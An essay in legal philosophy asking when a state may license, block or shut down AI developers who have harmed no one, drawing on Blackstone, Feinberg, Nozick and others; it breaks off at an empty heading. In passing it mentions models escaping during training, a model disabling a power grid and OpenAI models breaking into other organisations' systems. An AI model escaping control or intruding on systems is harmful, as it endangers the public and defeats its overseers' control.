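# Preventive justice and the licensing of AI developers who have harmed no one

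## Restraint before harm and why it needs its own justification

Preventive restraint is a coercive limit that a state puts on someone's liberty to avert future harm rather than to respond to past wrongdoing. Judges and officials have used it on individuals for centuries. They hold defendants before trial, quarantine carriers of contagious diseases and order people to keep away from places where they might offend. Some governments and legislators now want the same kind of power over AI developers, the companies or people who train AI models and decide on their release. They are mainly concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their time. Preventive justice is the set of principles on when a state may use such power and where it must stop.

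Suppose a company releases a model that deletes the patient records of several hospitals, and a court fines the company for skipping a test the law required. The company may think the fine is too high, but it knows what the fine is for. Now suppose a rival has trained a model and harmed nobody with it, but an official forbids its release because it might delete hospital records too. The rival has done nothing wrong, so the official can only point to an event that has not happened and, if the order works, never will. The rival may still lose far more money than the fined company, and the people who would have used its model lose something as well.

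### Four ways to restrain a developer

The official in the example might hold any of four powers. A licence is official permission that everyone must have before starting an activity, such as training a frontier model. Pre-release approval means that nobody may release a particular model until an authority has cleared it. A shutdown order is a command to withdraw, suspend or limit a model already in use. A ban forbids an activity to everyone, and nobody can apply for permission. These powers are no longer hypothetical, since in June 2026 the US government issued an order against two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutdown orders, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with bans.

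| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The wish to carry on the activity; nobody need be under suspicion | Everyone who wants to carry it on | As long as the scheme stands, though a single licence may expire |
| Pre-release approval | A model that is ready for release | Every developer under the rule, with a separate decision for each model | Until the authority clears the model, which may be never |
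| Shutdown order | An official's finding or fear about a model in use | A named developer | Until the order expires or an official or court lifts it |
| Outright ban | A legislature's judgement about a whole class of activity | Everyone | Until the legislature repeals it |

Pre-release approval is hard to classify in this table. The rule treats all developers alike, but a refusal is a judgement about one company's model and leaves that company in much the same position as the recipient of a shutdown order. Licensing also becomes both general and individual once an authority starts to turn applicants down. A developer that only has to apply has not been singled out, but it can still complain that the state has burdened careful developers along with careless ones, and that complaint needs a separate answer.

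The trigger also affects what evidence is available. An official who issues a shutdown order can look at what the model has done in use. One who refuses approval has test results, and a legislature that bans a class of models may have to reason about models nobody has built. The term a statute uses can mislead about duration, because a thirty-day suspension that an official may renew without limit comes close to a ban on that model.

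All of these powers differ from liability, which makes a developer pay or answer in court after harm has happened. A state that relies on liability alone never has to justify restraining someone who has harmed no one.

### Why punishment is easier to justify

Punishment and preventive restraint can both serve to prevent future crimes. In *Blackstone's Commentaries*, his 1760s treatise on English law, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that punishments do this by reforming the offender, disabling him from doing more mischief or deterring others by his example. It is therefore too simple to distinguish the two by saying that punishment is about the past and preventive restraint about the future. They differ in what entitles the state to burden a particular person for the sake of prevention.

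Past wrongdoing gives the state a reason to burden the wrongdoer and nobody else, and also limits how heavy the burden may be. In *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner* (Tzannetaki and Billis, 2020), Ashworth says the main achievement of "desert" theories of sentencing, which hold that a sentence should match the seriousness of the offence, was to make people think about proportionality. Zedner adds that few desert theorists are purists. Some let desert fix only the maximum sentence and allow judges to pursue other aims, such as prevention, below that maximum.

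There is no such maximum for someone who has done nothing wrong. If officials measure the restraint against the harm they fear, they can defend more restraint the worse that harm is, and people who expect catastrophe from AI can defend a great deal. Carol Steiker (2013), in *Proportionality as a Limit on Preventive Justice*, considers how far a strong proportionality rule should reassure sceptics of prevention, and finds that such a rule is hard to apply and has some less obvious costs. England's sentence of "imprisonment for public protection" applied only to convicted offenders, yet it kept many of them in custody for far longer than was proportionate, and Ashworth considers the evidence for this kind of incapacitation weak.

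Mistakes are harder to find when the state restrains people before any harm than when it punishes them afterward. *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction*, by the legal theorists Beyleveld and Brownsword, compares John Doe, whom a court convicts of a crime he did not commit, with Richard Roe, whom the state stops from committing a crime he might never have committed. Roe may be a false positive, meaning a person (or, here, a model) that officials judged dangerous but that would have caused no serious harm. Nobody can check, because the restraint removed his chance to show what he would have done. Beyleveld and Brownsword answer that courts have no direct access to the truth about Doe either, and that officials rely on evidence in both cases. That is true, but a new witness or another man's confession might still clear Doe. The developer of a withheld model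 can hope at most that someone else releases a similar one and that nothing bad happens.

Some dispute that punishing a past crime differs fundamentally from detaining someone to prevent a future one. Walen (2013) reports one such argument, by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, a review of essays on the subject. Schauer suggests that if a court could be as certain of a future crime as it must be of a past one, detaining the person beforehand might be no worse than punishing him later, and sometimes better. Walen replies that this ignores choice. Unlike the convict, the detainee has not chosen to commit a crime, and the state treats his choice as one more quantity to estimate. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, goes further and holds that people who treat each other as responsible agents must accept some risk that others will commit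 crimes against them.

Victor Tadros once shared Duff's view but has given it up. He imagines Jane, who runs a hostel for vulnerable people, most of them black. On a freezing night, a man well known for racism, violence and a lack of self-restraint asks to come in. Jane has good reason to think he may attack someone, so she turns him away, although he may fall seriously ill in the cold. Tadros thinks she acts reasonably, even though the man is a responsible adult who could have learned to control himself. Walen objects that Jane has a special duty to her residents, while a state owes the person it detains as much concern as the people he threatens. And if the man's reputation rests on earlier attacks, he may have lost his claim to trust by his own conduct, in which case the example has little bearing on people with a clean record.

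It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI developers. Walen and Duff are concerned with the respect due to persons, and a company is at most an association of persons. Besides, an official may block a release for fear that the model will misbehave or that a stranger will misuse it, without believing that the developer will choose to do wrong. Quarantine is then a closer comparison than pre-trial detention, since, as Beyleveld and Brownsword remark, nobody should think ill of the innocent carrier of a disease. But quarantine also takes liberty from blameless people, who are entitled to a reason for it.

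Governments have sometimes offered a weaker justification for restraint before harm by calling it regulation. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a majority of the US Supreme Court classed pretrial detention as regulatory because preventing danger to the community is a legitimate regulatory goal. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime and that much of it happens at night. Congress then puts the unemployed under curfew from dusk to dawn. Marshall argued that the majority's reasoning would make this curfew mere regulation too.

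The opposite tactic is to call burdensome prevention a form of punishment, so that it attracts the safeguards of a criminal trial. Nathan (2020) argues that coercive preventive orders are punitive. The legal philosopher John Gardner doubts that a punitive effect can be the test of what is criminal, because tobacco taxes and higher insurance premiums for bad drivers also attach disadvantages to what people do, and they do not become criminal law when they are severe. Gardner seems right, but Zedner (2010), in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, makes the dispute much less important by pointing out that a measure can be painful or take away liberty whether or not it is justified. Refusing a licence therefore needs a justification if the refusal bankrupts the developer, whether or not it counts as punishment.

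### Blackstone for and against

Lawyers who favour preventive restraint and lawyers who distrust it can both quote Blackstone. In his chapter on the means of preventing offences, he called preventive justice "preferable in all respects to punishing justice", because punishment, however necessary, is always harsh and disagreeable. Under the procedure he described, a justice of the peace who had probable ground to suspect someone of future misbehaviour could make him acknowledge a debt to the Crown, for instance of £100, and find others to stand surety for him. The debt was void if he kept the peace for the stated time; otherwise he and his sureties owed the money. The justice did not need to show that the suspect had committed any crime, and Blackstone denied that the bond was a punishment, "unless perhaps for a man's imprudence in giving just ground of apprehension". *A History of the Common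 Law Peace Bond* (Kilpatrick, 2001) records that the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 1954 that justices of the peace still possess this power, though its extent remains uncertain.

Blackstone traced the bond to a Saxon arrangement under which all the freemen of a neighbourhood stood pledge for each other's good behaviour. Like a licensing scheme, the pledge applied whether or not anyone was suspected, while the later bond is closer to an order against a named developer. Both were harsher than they sound. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, pointed out in *The Rationale of Punishment* that a demand for sureties needs a further penalty for people who cannot find any. This was usually prison, ordinarily for an indefinite time, and it fell on those without friends willing to take the risk. Similarly, a safety condition that only the richest AI companies can meet would amount to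 a ban on everyone else.

In the same volume of the *Commentaries*, Blackstone took the opposite position on the press. The liberty of the press, he wrote, consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". A writer may publish what he likes but must take the consequences if a court finds the work criminal. Free-speech lawyers now use the term prior restraint for a ban or permission requirement that applies before publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards. The US Supreme Court quoted Blackstone's definition when it explained the constitutional protection of the press in *Near v. Minnesota* (reproduced by Teaching American History). The definition is famous, but it may not describe the common law accurately. Bird (2020), in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech*, describes as conventional the view that Blackstone faithfully summarised the common law, and *Blackstone's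 Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that Americans of the early republic already disputed his accuracy.

Blackstone had two main reasons for his rule. The first was that licensing subjects everyone's opinions to the prejudices of one man, who becomes the judge of every controversy in learning, religion and government. The second was that a licenser is unnecessary, because a court can punish any abuse of the press after a fair trial, and that a press under an inspector can never serve a good purpose.

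Blackstone's support for preventive bonds is more consistent with his opposition to press licensing than it first seems. A bond required suspicion of a particular person, a judicial officer usually took it, and a court could discharge it. Most importantly, a bond to keep the peace forbade only what was already unlawful, whereas a licenser could stop lawful books without suspecting anyone in particular. So Blackstone's praise of prevention gives little support to an official who wants to forbid an otherwise lawful release. But his case against licensing is also limited, because it assumes that punishment afterwards can deal with the abuse. This assumption is plausible for a seditious pamphlet but would fail for a model that did more damage than any court could make its developer repair.

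### Ashworth and Zedner's framework

The most systematic modern attempt to say when prevention is just begins from doubts about Blackstone's confidence. Between 2010 and 2013 Ashworth and Zedner directed a research project on coercive measures states take in the name of prevention, and its main result was the book *Preventive Justice* (Ashworth and Zedner, 2014). According to the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project*, scholars had explored the justification of punishment at length but had given little attention to that of prevention, except in the case of terrorism.

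Ashworth and Zedner's framework rests on two duties of the state that are in tension. The state must protect people from harm, and it must also do justice to them by treating them as responsible moral agents, respecting their rights and using coercion only as a last resort. In a passage that Beyleveld and Brownsword quote, Ashworth and Zedner observe that protection may require officials to act before they have reasonable suspicion, on weaker evidence, or even against innocent people. According to the University of Oxford summary, the project's central paradox is that measures governments defend in the name of security tend to weaken an older kind of security, that of the individual against the state.

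The book examines these measures by type: stop-and-search powers and pre-trial detention, civil preventive orders, preventive criminal offences, the detention of offenders whom courts regard as dangerous, counter-terrorism powers, quarantine and the confinement of people with mental disorders, and immigration detention. Nicola Lacey's *Book review* (2015) credits the book with analysing "no fewer than nine families" of preventive measures. Most of them physically restrain individuals, so extending the book's conclusions to companies requires an argument.

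Civil preventive orders are a close model for some powers over AI. In the interview with Tzannetaki and Billis, Ashworth gives the example of an order against a person who may be a danger to children. The police apply to a court sitting as a civil court. If the court finds the danger likely, it imposes conditions, such as staying 200 metres away from playgrounds. Breaking a condition without reasonable excuse is a crime, and for many of these orders the maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person can go to prison for doing something that is lawful for everyone else, because of a prediction that nobody had to prove to the criminal standard. Ashworth and Zedner use the term "under-criminalisation" for cases like this, where the state takes penal measures without the protections of the criminal process. A shutdown order that carries criminal penalties for disobedience would have the same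 structure.

The project drew up a set of principles to limit preventive measures, and how strict each one is depends on which rights the measure would take away. *Preventive Justice*, the public funder UKRI's record of the project, mentions procedural rights at a public hearing, the least restrictive appropriate alternative, and principles for assessing risk. The least restrictive alternative principle would require officials to consider, before forbidding the release of a model altogether, whether it would be enough to limit the model to vetted users or remove one dangerous capability.

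Reviewers admired the book, but Carvalho (2015), in *Book Review*, objected that it essentially tries to extend the principles of punishment to prevention. On this reading, it therefore neglects the reasons that make prevention seem legitimate to liberals, which sometimes include respect for individual liberty. It also treats the principles of punishment as the solution when they may be part of the problem. The objection has some force in the case of AI. A regulator who delays a dangerous release may be protecting the freedom of many people, and rules that lawyers developed for a single defendant could give that too little weight.

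Beyleveld and Brownsword offer the best reply. A state ordinarily presumes that people are disposed to respect the basic rights of others, and it gives up that presumption both when it convicts someone and when it singles someone out as a likely offender. Both are adverse moral judgements, and the person is entitled to similar safeguards against both. The reply is convincing for an order based on distrust of a named developer, but much weaker for a licence that every developer needs, because officials have not yet judged anyone. Beyleveld and Brownsword do extend their demands to restrictions on whole classes of people, but the classes they discuss consist of people who fit a suspicious profile. Licensing therefore needs its own defence, as does restraint of a developer whom nobody accuses of anything.

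Principles this general will not decide cases by themselves. James Chalmers, a criminal lawyer at Glasgow, says in a review quoted by the bookseller Akademika that they help academics and policymakers see which questions to ask. For a judge ruling on a power over AI developers, the questions come in roughly this order.

1. Does the risk itself already wrong the people exposed to it? If so, a developer who has injured no one may still have wronged someone, and the state has a ground for restraint much like its ground for punishment.
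2. If the risk alone wrongs nobody, what entitles the state to stop this particular developer?
3. May the state demand a licence from everyone, including developers whom nobody suspects?
4. How strong must the evidence of danger be, and who has to produce it?
5. Does the restraint fall on speech, so that the rules against prior restraint apply?
6. Should it be a crime to build a model without permission, even if no harm follows?
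7. Can the developer challenge the decision before someone independent, and soon enough for a victory to be worth having?

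## Asking whether the risk itself already wrongs someone

People often judge that an act wronged someone even though it caused no damage. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never learns what happened, but most people would say that he wronged her. A developer who says "we have harmed no one" is assuming that whoever has caused no damage has done no wrong. If releasing a dangerous AI model is like pulling that trigger, a state that forbids it is preventing a wrong that would occur at the moment of release, whether or not damage followed. If releasing it is more like driving to work, which also puts strangers at some risk, the developer's complaint is much stronger.

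### The harm principle and Feinberg's rule

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. This is known as the harm principle, and Joel Feinberg gave it its standard modern form in *Harm to Others* (1984). In the version that Duff and Marshall (2015) quote, if a criminal law would effectively prevent harm to people other than the actor, that always counts in its favour, unless another means would be equally effective and do no more damage to other values.

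This wording tests a law by what it prevents. But Duff and Marshall point out that when Feinberg applies the principle, he asks whether the forbidden conduct is itself harmful. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about AI. A law against releasing untested models might prevent a disaster even though most untested models would have done no damage. Such a law easily passes the first test but is harder to defend under the second. Passing either test is not enough. *Harm Principles* argues that coercive regulation must meet further conditions, such as respect for basic rights and rules that are public, clear and not retroactive, so an official could not defend a secret ban on a model merely by showing that the model was dangerous.

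Nearly everything people do carries some risk to others, so Feinberg needed a rule for conduct that might cause harm. Under his rule, the state weighs the probability of the harm, its gravity, and the value of the conduct to the actor and to everyone else. The graver the harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may step in, though it is reasonable to run more risk for more valuable conduct. Under the official wording, the state should also prefer a milder measure that would work as well.

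Suppose a company wants to release a model that helps chemists design drugs. Its testers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use the model to make a poison that kills 500 people, so the expected toll is half a death. If the drugs would save hundreds of lives, Feinberg's rule favours release. But if the company could keep nearly all of that benefit by serving only vetted chemists, an unrestricted release would add considerable risk and very little value, and the rule would support making the company vet its users. It would not support a total ban, which would lose the benefit of the drugs for little extra safety.

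The rule is useful to a legislator, but it does not settle whether the company would wrong anyone by running the risk. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets which, and the people the drugs cure may not be the people the poison threatens.

### The case for a right against risk, and the case against

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right that others not expose them to the risk of damage, for instance to their health or property. The right is "prima facie", meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it, but it still puts the burden on whoever creates a risk to justify it to the people who bear it. A developer therefore could not simply reply that the state has failed to prove any damage.

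The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people can have a right not to be put at risk, even if the danger often comes to nothing, because risk can reduce a person's autonomy, her ability to shape her own life by choosing among acceptable options. If there is a hidden trap on a footpath, a walker who happens to take another path comes home unhurt, but she had one safe route fewer than she thought. This account explains local dangers well, but it fits a worldwide danger from AI less neatly, because such a danger affects all of a person's options equally and removes no particular one. Oberdiek could reply that it removes the option of living without the exposure, but it is hard to tell how much autonomy a person loses with that option if the risk is small and changes nothing she does.

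The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that risk is itself a harm. A probability of injury may describe how often injury follows in similar cases, or it may reflect how little an observer knows about this one. Perry argues that, in either sense, having been at risk does not by itself leave a person worse off once the danger has passed. This seems right about the sleeping stranger, who wakes up as well as she was before. But the man with the revolver may still have wronged her, because people can wrong each other without doing harm, as when a trespasser crosses an empty garden and leaves no mark. Perry's argument therefore counts against suing a developer for damages over a risk that came to nothing, but much less against forbidding the developer to create the risk.

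Adriana Placani takes a view between these, in which a risk of harm combines an objective probability and an expected severity with a judgement about how much the results matter. Communities differ in that judgement, so a risk-loving one may tolerate what a cautious one would not. This is a particular problem for AI, because a model that one community has accepted can do damage in another.

The best-known objection to a right against risk is that it would forbid driving. Every motorist exposes pedestrians to a small risk they never agreed to, and a right against even the smallest risk would rule that out. Defenders of the right have responded by appealing to fair exchange, consent and thresholds.

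### When a few firms expose everybody

Hansson holds that people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discusses a similar idea from Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return. The pedestrian who is at risk from drivers today will probably drive tomorrow, or at least ride in a bus. Nozick pointed out that even this exchange is not quite fair, since a child killed by a car has never had the chance to impose a comparable risk on anyone.

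With frontier AI, most of the public is in the child's position. Only a handful of firms can train such models, and a farmer who has never used one cannot expose those firms to a similar risk. The firms may answer that she gets something else in exchange, such as cheaper medicine. Perhaps she does, but Hansson's condition requires that the system work to her advantage, and a large total benefit does not guarantee that. The exchange may be fair only with regulation, such as a requirement that developers insure the public against accidents. Regulation would then help make the releases permissible, so a developer could not treat it purely as an imposition.

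Consent does even less to justify the risk a developer imposes. Customers can accept a company's terms of service, but their neighbours haven't agreed to anything. The company couldn't ask everyone in the world for consent, and if everyone had to agree, a single refusal would block any release.

A reply that seems more promising is that a person has a right only against risks above a certain size, and that ordinary driving falls below it. But a threshold for each person misses what is most troubling about a worldwide risk, which is the number of people exposed. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of death. A motorist who puts 100 people at exactly that risk causes an expected 0.0001 deaths. A developer who puts eight billion people at the same individual risk causes an expected 8,000, yet none of them has a stronger complaint than any of the motorist's 100. (These figures are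 illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI.) The threshold also does not distinguish 8,000 scattered deaths from a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies at once.

The most defensible view is probably that imposing a serious risk on people wrongs them, even if nothing happens, unless the risk is part of a fair exchange. On this view, the man with the revolver wrongs someone, but the careful motorist does not. A developer also wrongs people by releasing a model knowing that it could kill many of them and that they will get little in return. But the view does not imply wrongdoing by a developer who has tested a model thoroughly and still faces a ban because an official thinks that some danger remains. If the state may stop that developer too, does it owe the developer anything?

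### Nozick's reasons for forbidding some risks and allowing others

Nozick gives the fullest answer. He regards rights as boundaries around persons that others may not normally cross without consent. But he does not think a state should punish every crossing, because then even careful people could never be sure of escaping punishment for an accident. Nor does he think it should allow every crossing as long as the victim is fully compensated. People who know that a stranger may break their arm and pay for it will still be afraid, including many whose arms are never broken and who therefore receive nothing.

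Risky acts are harder to judge, since most of them end up crossing no boundary. Nozick considers a rule under which an act violates a person's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm reaches a certain threshold. The natural-rights tradition, to which he belongs, holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. But if the threshold were one penny, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10,000 loss would be a violation, because the expected loss is one penny. Nozick finds no principled way for his tradition to set the threshold higher.

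That leaves a state three ways of treating a risky act. It may forbid the act, allow it if the actor pays those he injures, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Paying everyone seems fairest to Nozick, but the cost of calculating and making the payments would be enormous. Paying only the injured is much cheaper, but it works only if the actor has the money, and nobody can compensate the dead. So Nozick asks whether a state may forbid risky acts to people who could not pay for the consequences. He worries that this would punish people whose acts would have injured no one.

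Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Any given epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anybody, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Nozick asks, "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" He concludes that the public may forbid the man to drive but must compensate him for what he loses. Under this principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding an act that only might harm others must compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage.

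Nozick thinks the public may have a right to forbid the act, but only if it pays the driver compensation. This is his reply to the objection that the public either has a right to forbid the act, and so owes nothing, or has no such right, and so should leave the driver alone. He also explains why the public need not bargain with the driver until he agrees to stop. Someone who buys bread is better off because of what the baker does, but someone who pays another person not to endanger him gains only what he would have had if that person had never existed. Nozick thinks the seller of such a "service" cannot demand a share of the profit.

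Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, sorts compensation for prohibitions by the kind of exchange each prohibition replaces. If the exchange would have made both sides better off, the state must pay something like the price they would have bargained for. A person who threatens to play Russian roulette on his neighbours just to be paid to stop gets nothing. Someone who creates a danger for his own reasons falls between these cases and receives only enough to remove his disadvantage. A developer with ordinary commercial motives belongs in this middle group, but one that announced a terrifying model just to sell its promise not to release it would get nothing, like the roulette player.

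### What the state owes the driver

The sum is smaller than it first appears, because a man who may not drive no longer has to pay for a car.

*Compensation = the cost of removing the disadvantage − the costs that the prohibition spares the person*

Suppose the driver would need $9,000 a year for taxis and would have spent $6,000 on fuel, insurance and repairs for his own car. The public owes him the $3,000 difference. If the added safety is worth less than $3,000 in total to the people who would benefit, they will not be willing to pay, and in Nozick's view the prohibition should not go ahead.

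Suppose that $2,000 of the $6,000 was the value of repairs he did himself. Giving up the car saves him that labour but only $4,000 in cash, so a payment of $3,000 leaves him $2,000 short. Nozick holds that if the man is poor, the public must cover the whole shortfall, so it owes him $5,000. If he has money to spare, $3,000 is enough. Someone rich enough to hire a chauffeur without noticing the expense may get nothing, because the prohibition has not disadvantaged him.

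Whether compensation is owed depends mainly on "disadvantage", which means a handicap compared with the normal situation of other people. Someone can be worse off without being disadvantaged in this sense. Nozick's example is a manufacturer whose neighbours stop him from using a very efficient but dangerous process. He loses money, but he has other profitable ways to make his product, and Nozick says they "clearly" owe him nothing. If the process were his only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks perhaps they should compensate him. Nozick admits that he has no worked-out theory of disadvantage. Handfield infers that it must be an objective measure, because Nozick does not compensate people for losing pleasures peculiar to them, so someone who loves hunting down wrongdoers in person gets nothing extra when the state takes over the job.

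### Nozick's pages on preventive restraint

Near the end of his argument for the state, Nozick applies the principle to preventive restraint, which he takes to include weekly reporting to an official, curfews and gun control laws. He first argues that such measures cannot be unjust merely because the people they restrict might have done no harm. Every legal system forbids people to punish offenders privately, even though some private avengers would punish only the guilty.

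Nozick gives more weight to whether the harm still depends on a further wrong decision. He had earlier compared two countries that threaten a neighbour. One is about to switch on a device that has some chance of conquering the neighbour, and the other is building up its army and might decide to attack in a few years. Even if the probabilities are equal, Nozick thinks the neighbour may strike first only against the device, because its owners need to make no further decision for the harm to occur. Similarly, he thinks preventive restraint may be legitimate against people who are incapable of deciding otherwise and so resemble mechanisms already in motion, but is impermissible against someone who has yet to choose wrongly.

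For AI, this distinction separates release from training. A developer that releases a model able to cause damage by itself has done everything necessary for the damage, as the owners of the device have. A developer that is only training a model still has to decide whether to release it, so a licence for training is harder to justify in Nozick's terms, unless the model could escape or do harm during training. Misuse is different because a stranger makes the decision to do wrong. Nozick mentions someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. A principle that protects acts which are harmless until someone decides to do wrong would also protect this publisher, and Nozick explicitly leaves laws against such publication out of his definition of preventive restraint. But he does not quite settle the matter, because he allows that a state might forbid acts whose only possible purpose is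 to help wrongdoers, and he rejects the idea that one person's guilt reduces another's responsibility.

Even where restraint is permissible, he insists that the people restrained be compensated. He suggests that the public might have to build those it locks up as a precaution a guarded resort with hotels and recreational facilities, pleasant enough that others would try to get in. He is not proposing this, but wants advocates of preventive detention to see what it would cost to do it justly. He condemns any scheme of preventive restraint that does not adequately provide for compensation, which leaves "little, if any, scope" for legitimate restraint of this kind.

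### Three developers

A large AI company would probably get nothing under these rules. Suppose that a withheld model would have brought in $2 billion and cost $1.5 billion to run and sell. The company has lost $500 million in profit, but as long as it can sell other models, it is like the manufacturer with the dangerous process. It might compare itself instead to the epileptic among other motorists, since its rivals are selling similar models. That comparison fails if the rivals' models are safer, because Nozick's manufacturer also had competitors whose best methods happened to be harmless. If the rivals' models are just as dangerous, the company has a stronger case for complaining that the state had no good reason to single it out than for demanding money.

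A small laboratory with a single product has a somewhat stronger claim. If switching to a safer product would cost it $3 million, and dropping the risky one would save it $2 million, the state would owe it at most $1 million. The state would owe even that only if bearing the expense would leave the laboratory worse off than people normally are, and engineers who can easily find new jobs may not end up that badly off. Help with insurance could matter more to the laboratory than cash. Nozick concluded, to his own surprise, that a state that forbids an important activity to people without liability insurance may have to help the poorest of them buy it. But he had in mind activities that almost everyone needs, such as driving, and training frontier models is hard to describe that way.

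The open-source developer, who gives a model away for anyone to download and modify, is the most awkward case. Under a ban, this person loses no sales and may even save $10,000 in hosting fees, so the formula awards no compensation. The satisfaction of sharing one's work does not count either, if Handfield is right that the measure is objective. Yet very many people publish what they make, and someone who alone may not do so does seem to be at a disadvantage. The state could compensate in kind, perhaps by paying for a secure service through which others could use the model without copying it. The developer might still argue that the state had no right to forbid publication at all, citing the alarm plans. The comparison is imperfect, since a published plan does no harm until a burglar uses it, while some models can act without anyone deciding to do wrong.

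The answers also depend on how one describes the activity. "Training a frontier model" is rare, but "writing software" is common and "earning a living" is nearly universal. Nozick concedes that almost any two acts count as the same or different under some description, so a lawyer on either side could choose a description that supports their case.

### Objections to paying for restraint

Many libertarians reject the principle because they think only consent can make it permissible to cross a person's boundary. Jared Warren (2026) collects their objections and adds his own in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*. Randy Barnett argued that compensation is what an offender owes after violating a right and cannot make the violation permissible. Murray Rothbard warned that once fear of other people's "risky" activities justifies force, there is virtually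 no limit to what a state may do. Warren strengthens this objection by noting that Nozick allows force even against procedures whose risks are merely unknown. That would give officials wide discretion over a new AI model, whose risks perhaps nobody yet understands.

Warren would replace Nozick's principle with a distinction between aggression and conduct that only makes aggression more likely. An armed robber who tries to enter a house has begun an attack, but known robbers who meet for pizza have not. The distinction is clear in these examples but much less clear for AI. A developer who releases a model that later disables a power grid has attacked nobody, but people still lose their electricity. Many of the theorists Warren defends also make an exception for imminent catastrophe, so the dispute over AI would become whether a catastrophe is imminent.

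The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds a tension within the book. To justify the principle, Nozick has to treat some rights as claims that others may override if they compensate the holder, but his later chapter on property holds that interference without consent is wrong even when compensation follows. The article also observes that he seems simply to assume that suppressing moderately risky activities causes no fear of its own. That assumption is doubtful for a power to shut down AI models, because developers who have never received an order may still hesitate to invest, and nobody would compensate them for that.

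Other critics think that the principle protects the public too little. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick, imagines a factory process that is dangerous enough to forbid. The neighbours may stop a rich owner from using it and pay him nothing. But if poor people open the same factory with donated money, the neighbours must first pay them enough to end their disadvantage. This would be so expensive that the neighbours would probably have to put up with the danger until the owners were no longer poor. Applied to AI, the public might have to tolerate a model from a struggling start-up that it could forbid Google to release. Most people believe that the risk someone may impose on others should not depend on their wealth, and Rabinowitz seems right to count this against the principle.

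His other example is a stronger objection to Nozick. A man owns several factories that together frighten everyone nearby, though none is dangerous enough by itself to justify a ban. The neighbours are entitled to order him to reduce the total risk. If he sells each factory to a different buyer, they lose that protection, because Nozick judges each person's act separately, yet the pollution stays the same. An AI company could split itself up in a similar way, with one subsidiary for each model. Nozick does suggest that where the aim is only to bring a total danger below some level, the public could pay enough people to abstain, and those willing to do so would compete on price. If five laboratories each added an equal risk and the public could tolerate three, it would pay the two that asked for the least money. But this would be slow and expensive, and a company might set up more laboratories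 in the hope of being paid not to run them.

Rabinowitz concludes that a society needs public rules that limit the total risk and assign permission to take a share of it, and that democratic procedures should decide who makes those rules. This approach suits frontier AI better than separate bargains, because a few developers together create a danger that everyone bears. But a limit on total risk does not explain why the state may stop one developer and let another continue.

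## Finding a ground for stopping a particular developer

A state that stops one developer but not its rivals needs a reason specific to that developer. A careful company may have tested its model as well as anyone knows how, while officials still believe the model is dangerous. A reckless company may have a similar model and knowingly skip its own safety tests to release sooner. A third company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had models that broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Legal philosophers have long argued over the similar question of when a state may confine a sane adult because he seems likely to commit a serious crime.

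### Desert or disease

Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, describes the American law of preventive detention as "desert/disease jurisprudence", under which the state may confine someone who deserves it for a crime, or someone whose mental disorder makes him not responsible for his actions. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State*, a review of a book by the law professor Michael Corrado, sets out two principles behind such a rule. The state may use force against the crimes of responsible people only by punishing them or threatening to, however dangerous they are. It may use preventive detention and treatment only on people who are dangerous because they lack responsibility. Under these principles, the state may not detain a sane man who has committed no crime, even if he is likely to kill someone.

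Morse considers several ways around this conclusion and rejects them. Legislators could stretch the idea of desert to keep dangerous offenders in prison longer, but he thinks this is incompatible with the theories of punishment that desert comes from. They could stretch the idea of disease, for instance to cover psychopaths, but he finds such extensions artificial or unworkable. Or they could openly weigh the detainee's liberty against everyone else's safety, which he calls coherent but politically and practically unacceptable.

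He admits that his rule makes the public less safe, and this is its weakest point. If a violent man stays free, the police can watch him, and he can hurt only so many people. The same rule would let a company that had broken no law release a model that might kill thousands.

Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, observes that citizens of free societies are used to substantial limits on their liberty for the common good, but especially fear the power to confine dangerous people or control them by "equally oppressive intrusions". An order to hold back a product is seldom as oppressive as prison, so it may not need a ground in desert or disease. A developer can rely on the rule requiring such a ground only if the order affects particular people almost as severely as confinement would.

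The law professor Sandra Mayson accepts the open weighing that Morse rejects. In *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* she argues that good consequences alone can justify preventive coercion, without any finding of fault, and that this approach might protect liberty and equality better. A legislature that may confine only the guilty and the sick has a reason to label more people guilty or sick. Some critics think that several American states have done this to sex offenders.

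### What the US Supreme Court has accepted

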